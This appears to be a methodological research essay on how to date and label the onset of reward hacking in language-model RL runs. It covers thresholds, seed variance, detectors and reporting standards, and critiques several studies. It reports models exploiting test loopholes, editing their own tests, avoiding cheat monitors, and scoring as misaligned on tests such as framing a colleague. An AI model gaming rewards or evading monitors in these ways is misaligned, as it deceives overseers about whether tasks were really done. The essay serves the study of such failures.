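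A label can also combine largely unrelated outcomes. Wong and colleagues label a run "hacked" even if the model's correct answers merely collapse, which happened in 12 of their 670 runs without any answers that strictly counted as hacks. In most of these runs the model was avoiding a monitor, so it is reasonable to count them as failures. But one collapse happened in an environment with no loophole, where the answers became very long. Taken literally, the rule would label that run hacked too.

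### Whether a clean run would have stayed clean

A run classified as clean has only been clean up to the last step checked. Wong and colleagues found that six of ten runs on their easier problems hacked by step 400. To test whether easier problems had only delayed hacking in the other four, they continued all ten runs to step 800 and measured each run's hack rate on the test set. The hack rates and the models' honest performance barely changed for any seed.

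This is good evidence that the four clean runs weren't going to start hacking late, as run 5 did. Its strength depends on the learning rate in the extra 400 steps. Wong and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which usually lowers the learning rate towards zero by the planned end of training. If the extension continued at a rate near zero, the model could hardly have changed, even if exploiting the flaw would have earned more reward. They extended only the runs on easier problems because their budget was limited.

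A clean label is much less certain for short runs. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces a published method for preventing reward hacking in a small simulated task. Its pilot runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and some of them showed no hacking. The paper warns that longer training might bring hacking back, and that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A clean label is therefore more meaningful when the log shows the model improving at the task.

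A run that looks hacked early can also look clean later. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model that could edit its own tests, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when a monitor suspected cheating. They compared two monitors at a moderate penalty. Over the first 120 steps, cheats made up 30% of passing answers with one monitor and 39% with the other, so neither seemed to work well. When they continued six pairs of runs, the share between steps 260 and 360 was 0% with the first monitor and 51% with the second.

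A run that crosses the threshold and later recovers counts as hacked if the label depends on whether the run ever crossed it, but as clean if the label depends only on the final rate. The first rule is useful for finding flaws in the environment, and the second for deciding whether to keep the model. A paper has to state which rule it used.

### Runs that never cross

Runs that never reach the threshold have no onset, and dropping them biases the median early. In the illustration, only six of the ten runs crossed the 50% threshold, and their median onset was step 123. The median for the recipe should include all ten runs. Counting the other four as later than any observed onset puts the median midway between the fifth and sixth onsets, at step 180.5. At the 2% and 10% thresholds, the medians for all ten runs are steps 87.5 and 111, compared with 80 and 108 for only the runs that crossed.

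Deng and colleagues set the onset of runs that never cross to the last training step, T. This is harmless for a median as long as more than half of the runs cross, but it has a large effect on a mean. The six onsets in the illustration add up to 784, so their mean is 131. Adding four onsets of 200 raises the mean to 158. If the same runs continued to step 400 and the four still hadn't crossed, the mean would be 238, although no model's behavior had changed.

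The mean calculated this way is the average number of steps that a run completes before crossing, with each run's count capped at T. Statisticians use the same quantity for patients' survival times. It can be compared between recipes only if they have the same T. This matters in Deng and colleagues' dataset of 325 runs of 33 recipes (about 75,000 training steps and 19.3 million rollouts) because the runs differ in length. Those of the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 193 steps in the test-overwriting environment and 400 in the lazy one.

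The median is probably T for the recipe on which the simulator and the five-run estimate both had zero error. That recipe's learning rate was 0.00003, compared with 0.00007 for the others. If hacking grows proportionally more slowly, a takeover that would normally come between steps 80 and 100 would come between steps 190 and 230, around or beyond the end of an average run.

Deng and colleagues' comparison of 20th percentiles gives better evidence than this estimate. The 20th percentile of onset is an early point that four out of five runs should get past without an onset. They randomly split the ten real runs of each recipe into two groups of five, a hundred times, and compared the groups' 20th percentiles. If even one run had crossed early, it would normally have lowered the 20th percentile of its group in every split. The error was zero, as it was for the medians. So it is almost certain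 that none of the ten runs reached 50%, and that all of them had the last step as their onset.

The simulator still deserves some credit for this recipe, because it correctly predicted that hacking would not become dominant. Reporting the share of runs that crossed the threshold as a separate figure from the median onset would make clear that the simulator was right about how the runs would be classified, not about when hacking would begin.

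### How far onsets differ between seeds

The same experiment gives an estimate of how much luck affects a single run. Across all recipes except the one with no crossings, the median onsets of the two groups of five real runs differed by 26.9% on average. The gap was smallest (9%) when training began with the easiest problems and largest (45%) when the problems that the untrained model hacked most often came last.

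These gaps give a rough estimate of how much onset varies between runs. If onsets within a recipe are normally distributed, the medians of two groups of five differ on average by about 0.6 standard deviations. A gap of 27% then implies a standard deviation of about 45% of the typical onset. For a recipe whose typical onset is step 100, about a third of runs would have onsets before step 55 or after step 145.

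At this spread, estimating a median onset with a standard error of 10% would take about 30 runs, or around 1,500 GPU-hours for the larger model. Five runs per recipe were also too few to rank the eight recipes reliably. The rankings from two groups of five runs had a correlation of 0.67.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* notes that the training software can give different results even with the same seed. Repeating a hacked run with its original seed therefore may not reproduce the hacking.

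Onset varies between runs of the same recipe, so when the typical onset is close to the horizon, chance decides which runs cross the threshold in time to be labeled hacked, and repeating the experiment could give a very different count. If the horizon is at least twice the typical onset, few labels are in doubt unless the runs have low ceilings.

### Reporting more than a label

The simplest alternative is to report the final hack rate of every run, as a list or a plot with one dot per run. Altman and Royston recommend keeping a measurement continuous and analyzing it with regression. They cite a study of liver disease in which blood bilirubin level explained 31% more of the variation when it was kept continuous than when it was split at the median.

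In the illustration, the average final rate depends on the horizon. It is 54% at step 200 and 43% at step 150, but no run jumps from clean to hacked because of a small difference. With a detector that catches 60% of hacks, the average at step 200 falls to 32%, and dividing by 0.6 recovers the true figure.

The last training batch is too noisy to give a reliable final hacking rate, so the rate needs to be measured separately. The sampling settings can also affect the result. Khalifa and colleagues found that one of their models hacked in 96% of its answers when it always chose the most likely next word and in 85% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. A second model hacked in about 60% under both settings. Wong and colleagues measure final rates on separate test problems and also change the name of the function that runs the tests. This measures how often a model hacks in a slightly new situation,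 which may differ from the rate in its last training batches.

The area under the hack-rate curve, divided by the number of steps, is the average hack rate over the whole run. It uses every batch, so it has little sampling noise, and it gives every run a value. It also combines how early hacking started with how far it went. Run 5 ended at 74% and run 7 at 30%, but run 5 started hacking so late that its average over 200 steps was 8%, compared with 12% for run 7. The average is the right measure of how many of the answers used in training were hacks, but the final rate is more useful to someone who plans to deploy the final model.

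Researchers who care mainly about when runs cross the threshold can plot the share that have crossed by each step. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) similarly plots the share of sequences in which the model had hacked by each game, using 20 sequences of ten Wordle games per model. In the illustration, with a 50% threshold, the curve rises by 10 percentage points at each of steps 81, 96, 113, 133, 173 and 188 and ends at 60%, with the runs that never crossed kept in the denominator.

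A Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard tool for survival data, adjusts for runs that ended at different steps. It assumes that the reason for stopping a run was unrelated to how close the run was to onset. If a team stopped runs because their hack rates were rising, that assumption fails and the curve makes the recipe look safer than it is.

The most complete alternative is to fit a single model to the hack rates from all the runs. Each run gets its own ceiling, midpoint and slope, drawn from a distribution shared by all runs of the recipe. Recipes can then be compared by their distributions, which may differ in ceiling, timing or speed of growth. The fitted model gives the probability that a new run would cross any threshold by any step, so nobody has to choose a threshold before the analysis. To allow for hacks clumping by prompt, the model should let the number of hacks in a batch vary more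 than it would if answers were independent.

Fitting such a model to ten runs is difficult. Runs 9 and 10 contain almost no information about when their growth might have started or how fast it would have been. At step 150, run 5 is compatible with nearly any ceiling above 3%, so the estimate of its ceiling would come mostly from the other runs. The model also needs a separate probability that a run never takes off. This is the same yes-or-no distinction as before, but it now allows for uncertainty about individual runs.

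Deng and colleagues' simulator takes a similar approach, producing 100 complete hack-rate curves for each recipe. A user could calculate any label or date from these curves.

When there is room for only a small table, three groups are better than two because the middle group shows that some runs were hard to classify. In the illustration, two runs stayed below 2%, two ended between 2% and 50%, and six ended above 50%. Altman and Royston note that using four or five groups can lose quite little information.

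## Testing whether a comparison depends on the definition

People usually date onsets and label runs to compare two things, such as two recipes or two sets of training problems. Some comparisons give the same result under every reasonable rule for dating or labeling, and others reverse when the rule changes. Readers can't tell which kind they have from a single onset date for each condition.

Two illustrative recipes have hack rates that follow logistic curves. Recipe A's curve has its midpoint at step 150 and a slope of 0.05, and recipe B's has its midpoint at step 120 and a slope of 0.2.

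| Threshold | Onset, recipe A | Onset, recipe B | Hacks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72 | 101 | A |
| 10% | 106 | 109 | A |
| 25% | 128 | 115 | B |
| 50% | 150 | 120 | B |

The 2% and 50% thresholds rank the recipes in opposite orders, each time by about 30 steps.

### When two curves can swap places

On the log-odds scale, each curve is a straight line. At a threshold with log-odds L, the difference between the two onsets is

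t_A − t_B = (m_A − m_B) + L(1/s_A − 1/s_B)

If the slopes are equal, the last term disappears and the difference is the same at every threshold, so the lines cannot swap order. If the slopes differ, the lines cross once. Here they cross at L = −2, a hack rate of about 12%.

A crossing matters only if its hack rate is within the range of thresholds people use. For thresholds from 2% to 50%, this happens when A, the slower recipe, has the later midpoint by less than 3.9(1/s_A − 1/s_B) steps, which is 58 steps in the example. For curves of any shape, a recipe whose hack rate is at least as high as the other's at every step never reaches a threshold later.

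Equal slopes guarantee the same order at every threshold only if both curves level off at the same value. Suppose two recipes both have a slope of 0.1, but the first has its midpoint at step 100 and levels off at 55%, while the second has its midpoint at step 110 and levels off at 100%. The first recipe reaches 2% earlier (step 67 versus step 71) but reaches 50% later (step 123 versus step 110).

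Recipes that share a starting model are less likely to swap order, because their lines begin at the same log-odds. If both slopes are constant, the lines move apart from there and never cross. Recipe B in the table could not have started from the same model as recipe A and kept a constant slope. Its line implies a hack rate of one answer in 26 billion at step 0, and no run samples enough answers to find an exploit that rare. A real curve like B's would have to stay nearly flat for a while and then climb quickly.

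The order of the training problems could produce that shape. Hacks gain little on easy problems, so if a run starts with those, hacking may stay rare until the hard ones arrive. Deng and colleagues used a 50% threshold throughout and found that an easy-to-hard order makes hacking worse. With a 2% threshold, the same order could look safer than a random one. They also used their simulator to search for reorderings of the same problems that delay hacking, and found some that let the model train 96.6% longer "without hacking". Under their threshold, a run in which 40% of answers are hacks still counts as "without hacking". Their simulator produces a hack rate for every step, so repeating the search with a 10% threshold would take little extra work.

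An imperfect detector can also reverse the order, even if it has the same error rates for both recipes. With perfect labels, recipe A reaches the 10% threshold first. If the detector misses 40% of hacks, an observed rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 16.7%, which B reaches at step 112 and A at step 118.

### Checking a comparison against other thresholds

For two recipes with several runs each, the check takes a few lines of code. It subtracts one recipe's median onset from the other's at each threshold, from just above the background rate to the lowest ceiling, and plots the difference. The error bars come from drawing whole runs at random with replacement, recalculating the plot, and repeating this a thousand times. Resampling individual answers would make the error bars far too narrow, because the differences between seeds are usually much larger than the sampling noise within a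 run.

If the difference keeps its sign across the whole range, the direction of the comparison doesn't depend on the threshold. But the results at different thresholds aren't independent evidence, because they all come from the same runs. If one recipe happened to draw lucky seeds, it could come out ahead at every threshold.

Showing that a reversal is real takes far more experiments than most teams can run. If onsets vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 45% of the typical onset, as the runs of Deng and colleagues roughly imply, then showing that A and B differ at the 50% threshold, where the gap is about 22% of the typical onset, would take around 100 runs of each recipe for an 80% chance of a significant result. At 49 GPU-hours per run, those 200 runs would take about 9,800 hours, slightly more than the roughly 9,000 hours used for their whole dataset of 325 runs. With ten runs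 each, a comparison like this usually can't establish which recipe hacks first, and a report should state that instead of picking the threshold at which the gap looks clearest.

### A larger bonus in CHERRL

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests whether hacking starts sooner when the bonus for the planted bias is larger. The experiment changes this bonus, called the bias strength, from the usual 0.5 to 0.3 and 1.0 in two runs, the slow VerInstruct format run and the abrupt HealthBench lexical run.

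| Measure | Strength 0.3 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format run: reference onset | 316 | 301 | 262 |
| Format run: shortcut reaches 20% | 171 | 171 | 169 |
| Format run: shortcut reaches 30% | 311 | 311 | 312 |
| Lexical run: reference onset | 133 | 91 | 70 |
| Lexical run: shortcut reaches 20% | 139 | 93 | 80 |
| Lexical run: shortcut reaches 60% | 168 | 111 | 100 |

In the lexical run, a larger bonus makes hacking emerge earlier under every measure. In the format run, it makes the reference onset 54 steps earlier but does not change when the shortcut spreads.

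The reference onset requires the reward gap to pass a threshold, and the gap depends on the size of the bonus:

reward gap = bias strength × share of answers that earn the bonus

A fixed gap of 0.10 therefore requires 33% of answers to earn the bonus at strength 0.3, 20% at strength 0.5, and only 10% at strength 1.0. With fixed thresholds, a larger bonus would move the reference onset earlier even if the model behaved identically.

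The researchers justify their gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 as 16%, 20% and 24% of the maximum bonus, which is correct only at strength 0.5. They don't mention rescaling them for the other strengths, but their onset dates suggest they might have. In the format run at strength 0.5, the shortcut had passed 20% long before step 301, so the reward gap must have been the slower signal. It was probably also the slower signal at step 443, the late end of the onset interval. If so, 16% of answers earned the bonus at step 301 and 24% at step 443. With fixed thresholds, 27% would have earned it by step 316 at strength 0.3. It would be strange for a smaller bonus to spread the shortcut that much faster.

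If they did rescale, all three dates mark the same share of answers, and the run with the largest bonus reached that share 54 steps sooner. That is weak evidence for an effect, because the dates seem to come from one run at each strength. If seeds matter as much here as in the coding runs of Deng and colleagues, two identical runs with onsets around step 300 would typically differ by about 150 steps. For the lexical run, the typical difference would be about 50 steps, and the onsets at the lowest and highest strengths are 63 steps apart. The three lexical onsets also fall in order of strength, which adds a little support, though three equivalent recipes would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

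The shortcut's share is also a biased measure for comparing strengths, because the researchers calculate it only among answers that score at least 0.99. At strength 0.3, an answer with the shortcut needs a quality score of 0.69 to be included. At 0.5 it needs 0.49, and at 1.0 it is included whatever its quality. Suppose 30% of answers without the shortcut score high enough, and 60%, 80% and 100% of answers with it do at the three strengths. A 20% share among high-scoring answers would then correspond to 11%, 9% and 7% of all answers. So even if the share reached 20% at the same step for all three strengths, the shortcut could have spread more slowly among all answers at the highest strength.

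Dividing the reward gap by the bias strength would solve both problems, because it gives the share of all answers that earn the bonus, which means the same thing at every strength. The general test is whether the condition being varied also appears in the definition of onset.

The researchers also conclude that the speed of growth after onset hardly depends on the bonus. The format run fits this conclusion, but in the lexical run, growth from 20% to 60% took 29 steps at strength 0.3, compared with 18 and 20 steps at the higher strengths.

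### A ranking that survives and an explanation that doesn't

The order in which the six main CHERRL runs began hacking depends much less on the definition. Their onset intervals don't overlap, so any of the twelve threshold pairs gives the same order, even with a different pair for each run. The HealthBench tone run comes first and the VerInstruct self-praise run last. This holds for shortcut thresholds between 15% and 30%, the range of the sweep.

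*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this order arises because a model finds a shortcut sooner if the shortcut already tends to appear in good answers. The researchers measure this tendency by dividing the odds that a successful answer uses the shortcut by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. They count an answer as successful if its score without the bonus is above 0.5. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between this odds ratio and the reference onset is −0.83, so higher ratios go with earlier hacking.

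The odds ratio also depends on the window, which the researchers set to the first 60 steps. With that window and the usual bonus, the ratio is 0.86 for the format run and 0.91 for the lexical run, which correctly suggests that the lexical run would start hacking first. Over the first 30 steps, the ratios are 1.01 and 0.78, which suggests the opposite. At strengths 0.3 and 1.0, the format run has the higher ratio in both windows, although it started hacking more than 180 steps later. The proposed cause of the onset ranking therefore depends on the window, even though the ranking itself doesn't depend on the threshold.

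### Later hacking on easier problems

In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, all ten unmonitored runs hacked on the standard problems, but only six of ten did on the easiest ones, where hacking also emerged about 70 steps later on average. Their rule is that hacks must outnumber correct answers, which requires a hack rate of 17% on the standard problems and 33% on the easiest. The higher threshold accounts for about 11 of the 70 steps if the log-odds of hacking rise by 0.08 per step.

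The slope would have to be about 0.013 to account for all 70 steps. At that slope, a run starting from a hack rate of 0.09% would need about 420 steps to reach even the 17% bar, which is more than the whole run lasts.

Training probably makes the bias somewhat smaller, because the model gets better at the problems before it starts to hack. On the standard set, the solve rate was about 35% when hacking emerged. If it rose by a similar amount on the easy set, to about 64%, the bars would be 26% and 39%, and the delay from the rule would shrink by about a third.

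The finding that easier problems delay hacking should hold at any threshold, but the size of the delay will depend on the threshold. If the typical onsets were steps 90 and 160, and both curves started at 0.09% and each had a constant slope, the easy set would lag by about 32 steps at a 2% threshold and 72 steps at 50%. The lag grows because the two lines start at the same point but have different slopes. The measured 70 steps may also understate the effect, since the average onset presumably leaves out the four easy runs that never hacked.

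The difference between ten hacked runs and six is less secure on its own. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so chance could plausibly produce it. The moving threshold could also contribute, because a run that levels off at a 30% hack rate would count as hacked on the standard problems and clean on the easy ones. Wong and colleagues could check this by applying one fixed threshold to the final hack rates, since they measured every trained model on the same test problems. Their monitored runs also hacked less often on easier problems, which makes a chance result less likely.

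### Dating one event by another

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that scores on their misalignment tests began to rise at about their 2% onset for hacking. As a claim about timing, this depends on two thresholds, one for hacking and one for misalignment.

Suppose that hacking follows the illustrative curve, with its midpoint at step 100 and a slope of 0.1, and that the share of misaligned test answers is always a tenth of the hack rate, so the two rise together. If a researcher dates misalignment from the point at which 2% of test answers are misaligned, it begins at step 86, when the hack rate is 20%. With a 2% threshold for hacking, misalignment seems to follow 25 steps later. With a 10% threshold it follows 8 steps later, and with a 50% threshold it comes 14 steps before hacking. A reader could take the 2% result as evidence that hacking causes misalignment and the 50% result as evidence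 that it doesn't.

MacDiarmid and colleagues chose a low threshold, which makes hacking look early and so favors the order their explanation predicts. The choice is still reasonable for their question, because anything that hacking causes should come after the first sustained hacking. But the size of any lag measured this way means little. A fairer comparison uses the step at which each series reaches half of its own final level. In the example, both do so at step 100. Plotting misalignment against the hack rate, with one point for each checkpoint, removes the need to date either series.

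A claim about timing also requires measuring misalignment throughout training. In their reproduction with open models, Golechha and colleagues published misalignment scores for every checkpoint of only one run. For each of the others, they chose a checkpoint by hand, just after hacking peaked. A score from a single checkpoint can show whether a hacking model is misaligned, but not when it became misaligned.

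They also found a case in which the order is wrong at any threshold. Before reinforcement learning, they trained some models on synthetic documents describing the hacks. This step alone made two of the four models, Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, significantly more misaligned, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such increase. If the baseline is the model before document training, misalignment in those two models began before the first training step in which they could hack, but it might appear to begin later or not at all if the baseline is the model at the start of reinforcement learning.

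The misalignment score is an average of six tests, and one test can account for most of a change in it. In the models that Golechha and colleagues trained on documents and then on hackable coding tasks, most of the increase came from Frame Colleague, a test of whether the model will frame a coworker. The last column below is calculated from their published scores.

| Model and seed | Average of six tests | Frame Colleague | Average of the other five |
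|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo-7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo-32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo-32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

For both models, seed 1 is more misaligned than seed 2 on the overall average but less misaligned when Frame Colleague is excluded. Someone comparing seeds to see whether earlier hacking leads to worse misalignment could get either answer, depending on whether they include Frame Colleague.

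The main claim, that learning to hack can make a model misaligned, doesn't need an onset date. The best evidence for it is a comparison with runs whose environment had no exploitable flaw, and the reproduction by Golechha and colleagues gave mixed results. When they combined the documents with prompts describing the hacks, all four models learned to hack, but misalignment rose significantly in three and fell significantly in GPT-OSS-120B. They also saw less misalignment when they penalized a model for drifting from its starting behavior during training, although the model still learned to hack. Two models with the same hack rate can therefore differ a lot in misalignment, so no hack-rate threshold can mark when misalignment starts in general.

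### What to report

Readers can repeat a comparison under their own rule only if they know how the original researchers measured and dated hacking. A report that compares onsets should include:

- The rule for the headline date, and whether the researchers fixed it before the runs. A team that changes the rule afterwards should give the dates under both versions.
- The number of rollouts per step, split into prompts and answers per prompt.
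- The detector's sensitivity and specificity, with the number of hand-labelled answers behind each, from early and late in training.
- The smoothing method. For the CHERRL runs with different bonuses, the researchers used a centred five-step average for the reference onset, an exponential average for the shortcut crossings in the format run and no smoothing for those in the lexical run, so dates from the same run aren't directly comparable.
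- Any persistence requirement, and whether the recorded onset is the first step of the qualifying stretch or the step at which the rule was satisfied.
- The horizon of each run, and the reason for stopping any run early. In the format run, the late end of the onset interval is step 443 at strength 0.5 but only "360+" at the other two strengths, so nobody can tell whether a different bonus made the onset more or less sharp.
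- The number of runs that never crossed, and how they enter the averages.
- The onset at three or more thresholds, such as 2%, 10% and 50%, or the whole plot of onset against threshold. If the conditions differ in their rewards or solve rates, the thresholds should be shares of all answers.
- The counts for every step and prompt: answers sampled, hacks, attempted hacks and correct answers, along with the seed.

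The counts matter most, because anyone who has them can calculate most of the other results. Deng and colleagues plan to release step-by-step records of their 325 runs. At 16 prompts per step, the counts from those runs would fill about 1.2 million rows, which an ordinary laptop can handle.
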